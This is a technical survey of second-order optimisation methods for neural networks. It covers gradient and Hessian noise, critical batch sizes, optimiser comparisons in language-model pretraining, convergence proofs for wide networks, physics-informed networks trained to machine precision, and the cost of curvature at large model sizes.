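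The leading term of the bound is proportional to the gradient noise times the Hessian noise, so reducing either one lowers it. If the Hessian estimates are very noisy, the gradient-only bounds apply. Noise also makes it harder to rule out saddles, raising the worst-case count for finding a point with no eigenvalue below $-\varepsilon_H$ from order $\varepsilon_H^{-3}$ to order $\varepsilon_H^{-5}$.

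Arjevani and colleagues assume that the method draws a new random sample at every point. If it can instead evaluate the same mini-batch at two points, the difference between the two gradients can replace the Hessian-vector product. Gradient-only methods then also reach $\varepsilon^{-3}$, provided each sample's gradient varies smoothly enough on average. Anyone training a network can evaluate a batch twice, so under this smoothness condition, using curvature does not improve the worst-case rate.

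### The critical batch size

When the batch is small, doubling it halves the number of steps needed to reach a given loss. Beyond the critical batch size, further increases reduce the number of steps less and less, and eventually not at all, because noise no longer limits progress. In 2018 McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI proposed estimating the critical batch size as the total variance of the single-example gradient divided by the squared length of the average gradient. In the one-parameter example this estimate is $\sigma^2/(h\theta)^2$, which grows as the parameter nears the minimum and the gradient shrinks.

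The critical batch size also depends on the optimiser. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, explain why with a noisy quadratic model, which extends the one-parameter example to $n$ independent directions. Direction $i$ has curvature $h_i$ and single-example gradient variance $c_i$. Under gradient descent with step size $\alpha$, its expected loss after $k$ steps is

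$$(1-\alpha h_i)^{2k}\,\ell_i(0) \;+\; \big(1-(1-\alpha h_i)^{2k}\big)\,\frac{\alpha c_i}{2B(2-\alpha h_i)},$$

where $\ell_i(0)$ is the starting loss. The starting loss decays exponentially, and a noise floor proportional to $1/B$ takes its place. Newton's method replaces $\alpha$ by $\alpha/h_i$. All directions then converge at the same speed, but the floor becomes $\alpha c_i/\big(2Bh_i(2-\alpha)\big)$. Where the curvature is small, dividing by it magnifies the noise along with the signal.

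Zhang and colleagues use 10,000 directions with $h_i = 1/i$ and $c_i = h_i$ to make their model resemble a real network. At the same small step size, the total noise floor of Newton's method is about a thousand times that of gradient descent. Shorter steps lower the floor for Newton's method but also slow its convergence.

The model also sets a limit on every optimiser. With $c_i = h_i$, minimising the loss is equivalent to estimating the mean of a Gaussian distribution from $N$ examples, and no method can get the expected loss below

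$$\frac{n}{2N}.$$

To reach a loss of 0.01 with 10,000 directions, any optimiser needs at least 500,000 examples. One full Newton step on a batch of 500,000 reaches that loss. Gradient descent would need more than 6,000 steps even without noise, because the flattest direction has a curvature of 1/10,000. At a batch size of one, Newton's method still needs 500,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues find that gradient descent with a well-chosen schedule of step sizes nearly matches the limit in this regime. In this model, preconditioning mostly reduces the number of steps rather than the amount of data needed, so it helps mainly when batches are large.

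Zhang and colleagues tested the prediction on five networks, four that classify images and a two-layer transformer trained on text. For every batch size they retuned plain gradient descent, momentum (which averages recent gradients), Adam, and K-FAC, which approximates each layer's curvature by a product of two smaller matrices. K-FAC had the largest critical batch size on all five networks. The ranking, with K-FAC first, Adam second and momentum third, was clearest on the transformer. Momentum gave no benefit at small batches. Adam and K-FAC sometimes saved steps even at the smallest batches, where the model predicts a small gain when the step size is fixed. On one of the image networks, the gaps between optimisers became much smaller when the researchers measured accuracy on the training set instead of held-out data.

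### A test on language-model pretraining

If noise determines how much preconditioning helps, the best optimiser may change with the batch size. Dang, Wen and Malladi tested this in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026), using a public benchmark for training a small GPT-style model with about 85 million parameters in its hidden weight matrices. Every run used roughly 1.7 billion tokens of web text, so runs with larger batches took fewer steps.

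They compared five optimisers. Adam and Lion treat each parameter separately, while Shampoo, SOAP and Muon transform the gradient of each weight matrix as a whole. The SOAP runs use a recent variant, KL-SOAP. For each optimiser at each batch size, they retuned the settings one at a time until they found no further improvement. The losses are cross-entropies on held-out text, calculated with natural logarithms and so given in nats.

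| Batch size, tokens | Steps, roughly | Lowest loss | Other gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 13,000 | SOAP | |
| 512,000 | 3,200 | SOAP | Muon ahead of Shampoo by 0.0035 |
| 1 million | 1,600 | SOAP | |
| 2 million | 800 | Shampoo | Muon behind by 0.0037, SOAP by 0.021 |

SOAP led by at most 0.012 nats at the three smaller batch sizes and came third at 2 million tokens. A gap of 0.021 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 2 per cent less probability on average. The winner changed in the same way when Dang and colleagues replaced weight decay with a method that keeps the size of each weight matrix fixed, although SOAP's lead over Shampoo at 1 million tokens was then only 0.0003 nats. Shampoo also overtook SOAP in a second training setup, which they did not fully retune.

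The exact ranking probably does not generalise. Dang and colleagues point out that the original SOAP experiments found the opposite trend, with SOAP's advantage over Shampoo growing as the batch size rose from 256,000 to 2 million tokens. Those experiments used a different model and the original version of SOAP. It is safer to conclude that a comparison at one batch size is weak evidence of how the optimisers compare at another.

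They also looked for a rule that would avoid retuning. Starting from good settings for Muon at a small batch size, they tried 216 ways of adjusting them for larger batches on the language model and 648 on an image classifier. No rule was best on both. For the language model, the best overall rule was to leave the learning rates (the step sizes) unchanged and raise the matrices' weight decay in proportion to the batch size. For the image classifier, it was to raise the learning rates with the square root of the batch size and leave weight decay unchanged. Once the batch reached 1 million tokens, two rules they derived from theory did worse on the language model than leaving the settings unchanged.

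Their explanation uses the noisy quadratic model, in which each direction has a curvature-to-noise ratio, $h_i^2/c_i$. When each matrix is a single number, Muon steps by the sign of the averaged gradient. The best learning rate for such an optimiser grows roughly with the square root of the batch size in directions where the ratio is low, and almost linearly where it is high. A network has directions of both kinds, so no single scaling rule suits them all.

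When curvature and noise differ between directions, changing the batch size can also reverse the ranking of gradient descent and Newton's method. Dang and colleagues prove that for every large enough budget of $T$ examples, there is a two-dimensional quadratic on which gradient descent does better at batch size 1 and Newton's method does better at batch size $T$, even when both use their best learning rate and momentum. In their example, one direction is flat and noisy and the other is sharp and free of noise. At batch size 1, Newton's method magnifies the noise in the flat direction, so it needs a small learning rate, which slows it down in the sharp direction. Gradient descent moves quickly along the sharp direction and slowly along the flat one, which suits this problem. At batch size $T$, there is only one step and much less noise, so Newton's method can correct both directions in that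 step, which gradient descent cannot do.

To see whether directions matter this much in a real model, they took checkpoints from a Muon run at 128,000 tokens per batch and continued each for 1,024 steps in several ways. One continuation kept the small batch. Another emulated a batch of 2 million tokens, with the learning rate multiplied by four, and ended with a higher loss. A third used small-batch updates in the 768 directions of highest curvature and large-batch updates in the rest. They measured curvature with the Gauss–Newton matrix, adjusted for Muon's preconditioning.

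Those 768 directions are about 0.001 per cent of the total, yet protecting them removed between 35 and 59.5 per cent of the extra loss for checkpoints from steps 1,000 to 9,000. Protecting 768 random directions changed the extra loss by at most 3 per cent. Protecting only the 16 sharpest directions removed up to 27 per cent. For checkpoints near the end of the run, when the learning rate was already falling, protecting any of these sets made no significant difference. The experiment covers only the period just after the switch, and it selects directions by curvature without measuring their noise.

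*The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (Abreu, Kakade and colleagues, 2025) found that a nearly exact Gauss–Newton method matched SOAP at batch sizes up to about 4 million tokens and outperformed it only at larger ones.

### How accurate does training need to be?

A very large batch can lower the noise floor, but the extra precision may matter little because the training loss is itself an average over a sample. Bollapragada and colleagues distinguish it from the expected loss, the average over all the data that the same source could produce, which matters for new data. In the one-parameter example, the minimum of the training loss on $N$ examples lies about $\sigma/(h\sqrt N)$ from the minimum of the expected loss, which equals the noise floor for a batch of $N$ examples.

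With $\sigma/h = 1$ and a million examples, the training minimum and the true minimum are about 0.001 apart. Suppose Newton's method converges quadratically to the training minimum, with errors of 0.1, 0.01, 0.0001 and $10^{-8}$. The excess expected loss is proportional to the squared distance to the true minimum, which on average is the squared error plus $0.001^2$. At an error of 0.01, the excess loss is 101 times its value at the exact training minimum. At 0.0001, it is 1.01 times that value. The step to $10^{-8}$ removes the last 1 per cent, and later steps gain practically nothing.

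This is an old argument for simple methods. Zhang and colleagues cite Bottou and Bousquet, who showed in 2008 that stochastic gradient descent competes well with more sophisticated optimisers once the amount of data is taken into account. The argument applies even more directly to a language model that sees each text once, because every batch is then a fresh sample and the limit $n/(2N)$ concerns the expected loss itself. With the 168 million parameters and 3 billion tokens that Meterez and colleagues used, the limit is 0.028 nats. This estimate is rough at best, since tokens are not independent and the loss is not quadratic. But it is larger than the gaps between Shampoo, Muon and SOAP in the table above, and no optimiser could remove it without more data.

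Using exact curvature may even hurt generalisation. According to Dang and colleagues, Wadia and colleagues showed in 2021 that some undamped exact second-order methods can discard information that helps a network generalise, at least when its first layer is fully connected and starts from suitably random weights. Dang and colleagues also cite work which finds that the effect of preconditioning depends on label noise and on how the target relates to the data.

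High accuracy matters more when the training targets contain no noise. For example, a network that solves a differential equation trains on an exact equation at points the user can choose, so a smaller training error can mean a more accurate solution.

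## When has the fast rate been proved or seen in neural networks?

Using the whole training set at every step removes mini-batch noise, and researchers can study second-order methods this way in two settings. The first is the theory of very wide networks, which includes a proof of quadratic convergence from a random start. The second is training small networks in double precision, mostly to solve differential equations. Second-order methods have brought these networks' errors close to the limit of computer arithmetic, but they took tens of thousands of steps rather than a handful.

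### Very wide networks are almost linear

In a wide layer, each parameter needs to move only slightly for the output to change by a given amount. Over such small moves the outputs $z(\theta)$ are nearly linear in the parameters:

$$z(\theta + d) \approx z(\theta) + J d,$$

where $J$ is the matrix of output derivatives, with one row per training example and one column per parameter. In 2018 Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed that the matrix $K = JJ^\top$ stays constant during gradient-descent training in the limit of infinite width. Each entry of $K$ is the inner product of the output gradients for two training examples, and the function that produces these entries is called the neural tangent kernel. A very wide network is still a nonlinear function of its input, but it behaves like a linear function of its parameters. With squared error, the training loss is then almost exactly quadratic,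 and Newton's method solves a quadratic problem in one step.

To see what the kernel does, let $r = z - y$ be the vector of residuals, where $y$ holds the targets, and let the loss be $\tfrac12\|r\|^2$. Gradient descent moves the parameters by $-\alpha J^\top r$, which changes the outputs by $-\alpha K r$, so

$$r_{k+1} \approx (I - \alpha K)\,r_k.$$

Gradient descent shrinks the residual along each eigenvector of $K$ at its own rate, and the smallest eigenvalue sets the slowest rate. A Gauss–Newton step instead solves $Jd = -r$, which removes the whole residual if the network is exactly linear.

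The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition from the section on minima also follows from the kernel. The squared length of the gradient is $r^\top K r$, which is at least $2\lambda_{\min}(K)$ times the loss, so the condition holds with $\mu = \lambda_{\min}(K)$ as long as this eigenvalue stays positive. The condition doesn't require isolated minima, so it can hold for a wide network, which has a whole surface of perfect fits.

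### A proof of quadratic convergence

Cai, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Gram-Gauss-Newton Method*, turned this picture into an algorithm. Their update is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - J^\top (JJ^\top)^{-1}(z - y).$$

This is the shortest step that would fit the training data exactly if the network were linear. It is the Gauss–Newton step with a pseudo-inverse, written so that the matrix to invert has one row per training example instead of one per parameter.

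The theorem covers a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units and a smooth activation, in which only the hidden weights are trained. Let $N$ be the number of training examples, $d$ the dimension of the inputs, and $\lambda_0 > 0$ the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel. Cai and colleagues require the width to be at least a constant times the larger of two quantities, $(N/\lambda_0)^4$ and $d\,(N/\lambda_0)^2\log(16N/\delta)$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random start, full-batch training satisfies

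$$\|r_{k+1}\| \le \frac{C}{\sqrt m}\,\|r_k\|^2$$

at every step, with a $C$ that does not depend on the width.

Unlike the local theorem, this result measures the error in the outputs, so it doesn't matter which perfect fit the parameters approach. It also starts from random parameters, which is possible because a sufficiently wide network has a perfect fit close to almost every random start.

The proof has the same structure as that of the local theorem. Let $\bar J$ be the average of the output derivatives along the straight line from $\theta_k$ to $\theta_{k+1}$. Then

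$$r_{k+1} = r_k - \bar J J^\top K^{-1} r_k = (J - \bar J)\,J^\top K^{-1} r_k.$$

The norm of $J - \bar J$ is at most $C/\sqrt m$ times the step length, for some constant $C$, and the step length is at most proportional to $\|r_k\|$. Multiplying by the factor $r_k$ already present gives a bound proportional to $\|r_k\|^2$.

The two-weight loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$ from earlier sections shows the effect without any approximation. Its residual is $r = ab - 1$, and the Gram–Gauss–Newton step changes it to

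$$\frac{ab}{(a^2+b^2)^2}\,r^2.$$

The table starts from $a = 2$, $b = 1$ and also shows what happens if each step is only half as long.

| Step | Residual, full steps | Residual, half steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.00053 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.000000023 | 0.13 |
| 4 | $4 \times 10^{-17}$ | 0.068 |

With full steps, the number of correct digits doubles each time, although the minima form a curve. With half steps, convergence is linear.

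Widening the network makes the squared term smaller. Suppose the network has 1,000 such pairs of weights instead of one, and its output is the sum of the products divided by $\sqrt{1000}$. If the weights have a typical size of 1 and the output again starts at 2, the first full step leaves a residual of about 0.0005 instead of 0.08. As the width tends to infinity, the residual after one step tends to zero.

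The theorem requires networks far wider than any in use. Ignoring constants and taking $\lambda_0 = 1$, 100 training examples require $10^8$ hidden units and 1,000 examples require $10^{12}$. If $\lambda_0$ is 0.1, both widths are 10,000 times larger. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that practical networks are much narrower and present the theorem as a motivation for their algorithm. The width requirement is sufficient but not necessary, as the two-weight example shows, so narrower networks could still converge quadratically.

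### Mini-batches bring the rate back to linear

The same paper proves a second theorem for training that cycles through fixed mini-batches. In this setting convergence is only linear, with a guaranteed factor of $1 - c\,\lambda_0^2/N^2$ per pass through the data, where $c$ is a constant. The required width grows as $N^{18}/\lambda_0^{16}$, which gives $10^{36}$ units for 100 examples with $\lambda_0 = 1$.

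Two training examples are enough to explain the loss of speed. Steps alternate between the examples, and each step fits one exactly but disturbs the fit to the other. If the network is linear and the two output gradients meet at an angle $\varphi$, each pass multiplies the error by $\cos^2\varphi$. This cuts the error by 75 per cent per pass at 60 degrees, but by only 3 per cent at 10 degrees. The error still goes to zero with a fixed batch size, because the network can fit every example and there is no noise floor.

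Cai and colleagues tested the mini-batch version on two tasks with ResNet-32, a standard image network, in batches of 128. The training loss fell to nearly zero within 30 passes through a set of 60,000 photographs of faces labelled with the person's age. It fell much faster than with stochastic gradient descent, in both passes and computing time. The runs used damping and mini-batches, so even the theory for wide networks would predict a linear rate at best.

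### Regularised Newton on a wide network

Gram–Gauss–Newton omits the curvature of the network. In *Convergence Analysis of Newton's Method for Neural Networks in the Overparameterized Limit*, Riedl, Spiliopoulos and Sirignano included it and proved results for Newton's method with the full Hessian plus damping. Their network has one hidden layer of $m$ units and an output scaled by $1/m^\beta$, with $\beta$ between 1/2 and 1. The damping is $\gamma/m^{2\beta-1}$, so it shrinks as the network widens.

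In the limit of infinite width, a full step multiplies the error along an eigenvector of the kernel with eigenvalue $\lambda$ by

$$1 - \frac{\lambda}{\gamma+\lambda} = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma+\lambda}.$$

This is the factor for constant damping from the first section, with the kernel's eigenvalue in place of the Hessian's. Convergence is still linear, but the rate hardly varies between eigenvectors when $\gamma$ is small. The small eigenvalues of the kernel usually belong to rapidly oscillating patterns in the target, which gradient descent learns last. For example, if $\lambda = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.0001$, gradient descent with step size 1 multiplies the error along that eigenvector by 0.999 at each step, so it needs about 2,300 steps for each correct digit. Damped Newton multiplies the same error by about 0.09 and gains about one digit per step.

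Without damping, the factor is zero and the method reaches a perfect fit in one step. Riedl and colleagues confirmed the trend with small tanh networks on 16 data points.

They also explain why their theorem contains no quadratic rate. At infinite width the network is linear in its parameters, the loss is quadratic and the Hessian is constant. Newton's method therefore has no changing curvature to adapt to as it approaches the minimum. A constant Hessian removes the squared term, however, and would by itself give one-step convergence. The linear term that remains comes from the damping. The two theorems fit together if the error of a wide but finite network behaves roughly like

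$$\|r_{k+1}\| \lesssim \frac{\gamma}{\gamma+\lambda_{\min}}\,\|r_k\| + \frac{C}{\sqrt m}\,\|r_k\|^2.$$

Cai and colleagues set the first term to zero by using no damping, and the infinite-width limit sets the second to zero.

The result is weaker for networks of finite width. The bound on the final error is the sum of a term that shrinks at the linear rate and a term that depends on the width $m$ but does not shrink with further steps. The second term falls fastest with width when $\beta = 3/4$. It is then proportional to $m^{-1/4}$, so reducing it tenfold takes 10,000 times as many units. The theorem therefore doesn't establish a rate of convergence to zero for any fixed network.

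The analysis also shows how width protects against saddle points. The part of the Hessian that can have negative eigenvalues splits into one small block per hidden unit, and these blocks shrink relative to the damping as the network widens. So the damped Hessian stays positive definite throughout training if the network is wide enough. This result does not cover Rowan's much narrower networks, where exact Newton reached saddle points.

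In the paper's main experiment, a network with 1,000 hidden units fitted 128 points of a curve with several high-frequency components. On average over 100 runs, damped Newton reduced the loss much faster than gradient descent and Adam, in both steps and computing time.

### Other linear rates

Several other proofs for wide networks give linear rates, each for a reason that has little to do with the network itself.

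Zhang, Martens and Grosse (2019), in *Fast Convergence of Natural Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Neural Networks*, analysed natural gradient descent, which uses the Fisher information matrix as its curvature matrix. With squared error, that matrix equals the Gauss–Newton matrix, so their update is the one Cai and colleagues found independently, multiplied by a step size $\eta$. They prove

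$$\|r_k\|^2 \le (1-\eta)^k\,\|r_0\|^2$$

if $J$ starts with full row rank and changes little during training. The more $J$ may change, the smaller the permitted $\eta$. A step size below one leaves part of the residual behind even on a linear network, as in the half-step column above. They also note that one iteration suffices at infinite width.

Arbel, Menegaux and Wolinski (2023), in *Rethinking Gauss-Newton for learning over-parameterized models*, studied networks whose hidden features can change substantially during training, which the kernel theory excludes. They let the step size tend to zero, so that training follows a continuous path. With squared error and no damping, the residual on that path satisfies $dr/dt = -r$ whatever the eigenvalues of the kernel, so it decays exponentially, the continuous version of a linear rate. Continuous-time analysis can't show the quadratic rate, which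 depends on taking full steps. Their guarantee requires the output weights to start close to their best values, since the path may otherwise diverge in finite time.

*A Riemannian Optimization Perspective of the Gauss-Newton Method for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Cayci, 2024) proved exponential convergence rates that do not depend on the kernel's smallest eigenvalue. The result covers networks with fewer parameters than training examples, where a perfect fit may not exist. With more parameters than examples, the Gauss–Newton matrix is singular and the method needs damping.

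| Proof | Method | Rate | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Gauss–Newton, full batch | quadratic | |
| Cai and colleagues | Gauss–Newton, mini-batches | linear | each batch disturbs the others |
| Riedl and colleagues | damped Newton, infinite width | linear | damping |
| Zhang and colleagues | natural gradient | linear | step size below one |
| Arbel and colleagues | Gauss–Newton | exponential | infinitesimal steps |
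| Cayci | damped Gauss–Newton | exponential | infinitesimal steps, damping |

### How to recognise the fast rate in an experiment

On a plot of the logarithm of the error against the number of steps, linear convergence is a straight line and superlinear convergence bends downwards. With quadratic convergence, each step drops twice as far as the one before.

Three successive errors are enough for a numerical test. The quantity

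$$p_k = \frac{\log(e_{k+1}/e_k)}{\log(e_k/e_{k-1})}$$

is close to 1 for linear convergence and close to 2 for quadratic convergence. For the full steps in the two-weight example it is 1.98 and then 2.00, and for the half steps it stays near 1.02. The test works equally well on the loss when the best possible loss is zero, since squaring every error doubles both logarithms. A low final error or a smaller number of steps is weaker evidence, because a steeper straight line would produce both.

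Arithmetic precision limits how many steps of quadratic convergence can be seen. Single precision stores about seven significant digits, so a quadratically convergent run with errors of $10^{-1}$, $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-4}$ would reach the rounding limit at the next step. Only two or three points of the fast phase might be visible. Double precision stores about 16 digits and usually adds one more step. Most deep learning uses single precision or less, which would hide most of the fast phase even if it occurred.

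### Physics-informed networks

Small networks that solve differential equations are the best place to look for the fast rate. A physics-informed neural network takes a position, and often a time, as input and outputs the unknown solution's value there. Its loss measures how badly that output violates the equation.

*Self-Scaled Broyden Family of Quasi-Newton Methods in JAX* provides a typical example, the Poisson equation $-\Delta u = f$ on a cube, where $\Delta u$ is the sum of the second derivatives of $u$ in the three directions. The loss is

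$$\frac{1}{2N_1}\sum_{i=1}^{N_1}\big(\Delta u_\theta(x_i)+f(x_i)\big)^2 + \frac{1}{2N_2}\sum_{j=1}^{N_2}\big(u_\theta(x_j)-u^*(x_j)\big)^2.$$

The first sum runs over 5,000 random points inside the cube, called collocation points, and the second over 800 points on its surface, where the solution $u^*$ is known. The network has two hidden layers of 32 tanh units each and 1,217 parameters in total.

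This setting restores several conditions of the local theorem:

- The derivatives can be exact. The targets contain no noise, and the optimiser can use all the collocation points at every step.
- The Hessian changes smoothly, because tanh has no corners.
- The linear solve is affordable. A dense matrix for 1,217 parameters has 1.5 million entries and takes up about 12 megabytes in double precision.

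A perfect fit would also make the Gauss–Newton matrix equal to the Hessian at the solution. The Poisson example has more residuals than parameters, so a perfect fit may not exist. However, a residual of $10^{-8}$ at the best fit would add only a tiny linear term to the Gauss–Newton error.

Two conditions remain in doubt, because training still starts far from a minimum and the smallest eigenvalues may be extremely small. In *Competitive Physics Informed Networks*, Zeng, Kothari and colleagues (2022) reported that physics-informed networks typically reached only about 0.1 per cent relative error, and suggested that the squared loss was the likely cause. A discretised differential equation often has a large condition number, the ratio between the largest and smallest amounts by which it stretches a vector. Squaring the residuals squares this ratio, so $10^4$ becomes $10^8$, and gradient descent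 needs proportionally more steps.

Large condition numbers also reduce the accuracy of the linear solve. In double precision, a condition number of $10^{12}$ typically leaves only about four correct digits in the step. Newton's method then converges at a very fast linear rate instead of a quadratic one, as it would with an inexact solver.

### Quasi-Newton methods on these networks

The most popular second-order methods for physics-informed networks are variants of BFGS, which learn the curvature from successive gradients. Let $s_k$ be the last step and $q_k$ the change in the gradient over that step. The method updates its estimate $P$ of the inverse Hessian so that

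$$P_{k+1}\,q_k = s_k.$$

This is called the secant equation, and the true inverse Hessian satisfies it exactly on a quadratic loss. *From Non-Convex Self-Concordant Regularization to Scalable Quasi-Newton Training of PINNs* (2026) notes that these updates typically need $s_k^\top q_k > 0$ to keep $P$ positive definite, and that a suitable line search can ensure this condition.

Self-scaled versions also rescale the old estimate before adding new information, so that the estimate follows changes in the overall size of the curvature. The two main forms, self-scaled BFGS and self-scaled Broyden, belong to the same family of updates.

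*Self-Scaled Broyden Family of Quasi-Newton Methods in JAX* (2026) found that self-scaled BFGS and self-scaled Broyden both reached lower errors in fewer iterations than the ordinary versions on the Poisson problem. Two later papers cite earlier comparisons that found larger gains. *PINNeval* (2026) reports that self-scaled Broyden with a line search reached relative errors several orders of magnitude below those of Adam, BFGS and L-BFGS on standard problems. *Towards solving General Relativity with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) cites a study of several systems of differential equations in which self-scaled Broyden left much smaller residuals and solution errors than Adam or BFGS.

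These results show that curvature helps a great deal, but they are not evidence of quadratic convergence. Each step measures how the gradient changes in only one direction, even when the old curvature estimate is rescaled, and the Poisson network has 1,217 directions. On an exactly quadratic loss with exact line searches, BFGS can need as many steps as there are parameters. It can converge superlinearly near a good minimum, but the error curve bends gradually over hundreds or thousands of steps, and the order estimate $p_k$ may barely exceed 1 at any one step. Either this gradual superlinear convergence or faster linear convergence would produce the reported advantages in final error and iteration count.

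Quasi-Newton methods also need the collocation points to stay fixed for long periods. *High precision PINNs in unbounded domains* (2025), which trains first with Adam and then with a self-scaled method, notes that full-batch methods such as BFGS work poorly with random resampling because they rely on past steps. If the points change between two gradient evaluations, the gradient difference $q_k$ reflects that change as well as the curvature, which introduces an error into the estimate of the inverse Hessian.

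For a linear differential equation and squared error, choosing the best output weights with the hidden layers fixed is a quadratic problem, so one exact linear solve gives the answer without iteration. Qadeer and Stinis (2026), in *Improving the accuracy of physics-informed neural networks via last-layer retraining*, used this structure to improve networks after training. They searched for the best approximation in a space of functions taken from the trained network and reduced the network's error by four to five orders of magnitude. The hidden layers had evidently learned functions that could be combined into a much better solution than training had found.

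### Training to machine precision

The most accurate results so far come from Gauss–Newton methods. In *Discovery of Unstable Singularities*, Wang, Bennani and colleagues (2025) searched for solutions of fluid equations that become infinite in finite time, specifically unstable ones, which the slightest disturbance of the starting conditions destroys. These are hard to find with ordinary simulations, and a computer-assisted proof that one exists needs a very accurate approximation to start from.

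Wang and colleagues used tanh networks with a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of parameters. Earlier applications of natural-gradient and Gauss–Newton methods to physics-informed networks, some of them based on K-FAC, had mostly simplified the structure of the curvature matrix. Wang and colleagues kept the full matrix $G$ and added damping, which they adjusted during training. Their optimiser computed the step size and momentum automatically.

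In one test on a simplified one-dimensional fluid model, this optimiser reached a maximum residual of about $10^{-8}$ within 50,000 iterations, or about three hours on one A100 GPU. The baseline, Adam followed by L-BFGS, converged much more slowly and to a clearly larger residual.

The run took too many iterations for the residual to have been squared at each step over most of it. If the residual started near 1, falling to $10^{-8}$ in 50,000 steps means gaining an average of one correct digit about every 6,000 steps. There could still have been a short fast phase at the end, but two features of the method make that unlikely.

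One problem is that the method estimates the curvature matrix $G$ instead of computing it. Each iteration adds a random rank-one matrix to a moving average. With thousands of parameters, the average can have full rank only after thousands of iterations, and by then the oldest matrices come from outdated parameter values. If the error in the estimate does not shrink, the method converges at best linearly. Wang and colleagues say that a constant step size of 1, which the quadratic rate requires, would work with an exact $G$ but not with their estimate.

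The other is the level at which training stops improving. Wang and colleagues could not get residuals much below $10^{-8}$ with a single network. If a quadratically convergent method with a moderate constant were approaching a perfect fit, it would go from $10^{-8}$ to the rounding limit in one step. So either the optimiser never entered the fast phase or the network could not represent the solution any better.

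### A second network as a Newton step

Wang and colleagues got past this limit by training a second network to correct the first. They write the exact solution as

$$\Phi = \Phi_1 + \varepsilon\,\Phi_2,$$

where $\Phi_1$ is the output of the first network, $\varepsilon$ is the small size of its error, and the second network learns $\Phi_2$. Substituting this into the differential equation gives a linear equation for $\Phi_2$, apart from terms of order $\varepsilon^2$.

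For the one-dimensional model, the second network lowered the maximum residual by five orders of magnitude, to about $10^{-13}$, which is close to the limit of double precision once rounding errors accumulate. The table gives the best results for the three systems in the study.

| System | Solutions | Maximum residual |
|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional model | stable, first unstable | $10^{-13}$, with two networks |
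| One-dimensional model | second unstable | $10^{-7}$ |
| Flow through a porous medium | stable, first unstable | $10^{-11}$ and $10^{-10}$, with two networks |
| Boussinesq equations for buoyant flow | stable, first three unstable | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |

An earlier physics-informed network had reached about $10^{-3}$ on the Boussinesq equations. Wang and colleagues also built known symmetries and the behaviour at infinity into their networks, so the improvement is not due to the optimiser alone.

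The correction has the form of a Newton step on the differential equation itself, which means linearising the equation at the current solution, solving the linear equation and adding the result. Solving it exactly would leave an error of order $\varepsilon^2$, so an error of $10^{-8}$ would fall to about $10^{-16}$. The observed fall to $10^{-13}$ is the closest these experiments come to squaring the error. But one step is not enough to establish a rate, and this one required training a new network by the slower method.

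A follow-up, *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks* (2025), used the same optimiser and multi-stage training, and also normalised steep gradients. It reached residuals of order $10^{-13}$ in three further settings and confirmed a fourth unstable solution for flow through a porous medium.

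## What does curvature cost at today's model sizes?

The physics-informed networks in the previous section are small enough that one accelerator (a chip used to train neural networks) can hold their full curvature matrix. The size of this matrix grows with the square of the number of parameters, and the largest language models have about a trillion parameters.

### Storing and inverting a full Hessian

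In single precision, a Hessian for $n$ parameters takes up $4n^2$ bytes. Because the matrix is symmetric, storing only half of it roughly halves this. Solving for the Newton step by Cholesky factorisation, the standard direct method for positive definite matrices, takes about $n^3/3$ arithmetic operations.

| Parameters | Memory for ordinary training | Full Hessian | Operations for one solve |
|---|---|---|---|
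| 150 million | 2.4 GB | 90 petabytes | $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 7 billion | 112 GB | about 200 exabytes | $1.1 \times 10^{29}$ |
| 1 trillion | 16 TB | $4 \times 10^{24}$ bytes | $3.3 \times 10^{35}$ |

The second column uses a figure from *Navigating LLM Valley* (Ranganath, 2026). Training with AdamW, the usual version of Adam for language models, takes up to 16 bytes of memory per parameter. This includes the weights, a high-precision copy of them, the gradient and two running averages, but not each layer's intermediate results.

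An NVIDIA B300 accelerator has 288 GB of memory, enough to store the Hessian of a network with about 268,000 parameters. Just storing the Hessian would take over 300,000 of these accelerators for the 150-million-parameter model and almost 700 million for the 7-billion-parameter model.

The solve is even less feasible. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so a full run of the smallest model on 3 billion tokens takes $2.7 \times 10^{18}$ operations. A single dense solve takes as many operations as 400,000 such runs. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. One Newton step for a model with 1.1 billion parameters would take about that many, and one for 7 billion parameters would take about 230 times as many.

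### Multiplying by a Hessian without forming it

Many methods need only the product of the Hessian with a vector $v$, which takes far less work than the matrix itself. Let $g$ be the gradient. Its inner product with a fixed $v$ is a single number that depends on the parameters, and differentiating that number gives

$$Hv = \nabla\big(g^\top v\big).$$

For the two-weight loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$ and $v = (1, 0)$, the inner product of the loss gradient and $v$ is $b(ab-1)$. The gradient of this inner product is $(b^2,\ 2ab-1)$, which is the first column of the Hessian.

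A Hessian-vector product takes about as much compute as three gradients, judging by the number of matrix multiplications in one layer. A gradient takes three multiplications, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, where the gradients of the weights and of the layer's input are computed. Differentiating each of these three takes two more, which makes nine in all. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the same count in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*. In *How to compute Hessian-vector products?*, Dagréou, Ablin and colleagues (2024) timed these products on several deep networks in JAX and PyTorch, the two main deep-learning libraries, and confirmed that they take only moderately longer than a gradient.

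Products with the Gauss–Newton matrix take less computation than products with the Hessian because they don't require differentiating the network twice. According to Abreu and colleagues, computing a gradient of the Gauss–Newton quadratic model takes only one more forward pass than ordinary backpropagation.

Hessian-vector products are harder to compute through attention layers because they require differentiating through the backward pass, which the fast attention routines in common use don't support. Plain attention code does, but it uses much more memory. *FlashBoB* (2026) provides a replacement routine that computes the second pass exactly. *GradMem* (2026) uses a training method that also differentiates through gradient steps. It reports that a purpose-built routine cut the backward pass at 1,024 tokens from about 1,000 to 600 milliseconds, and peak memory from about 60 to 30 GB.

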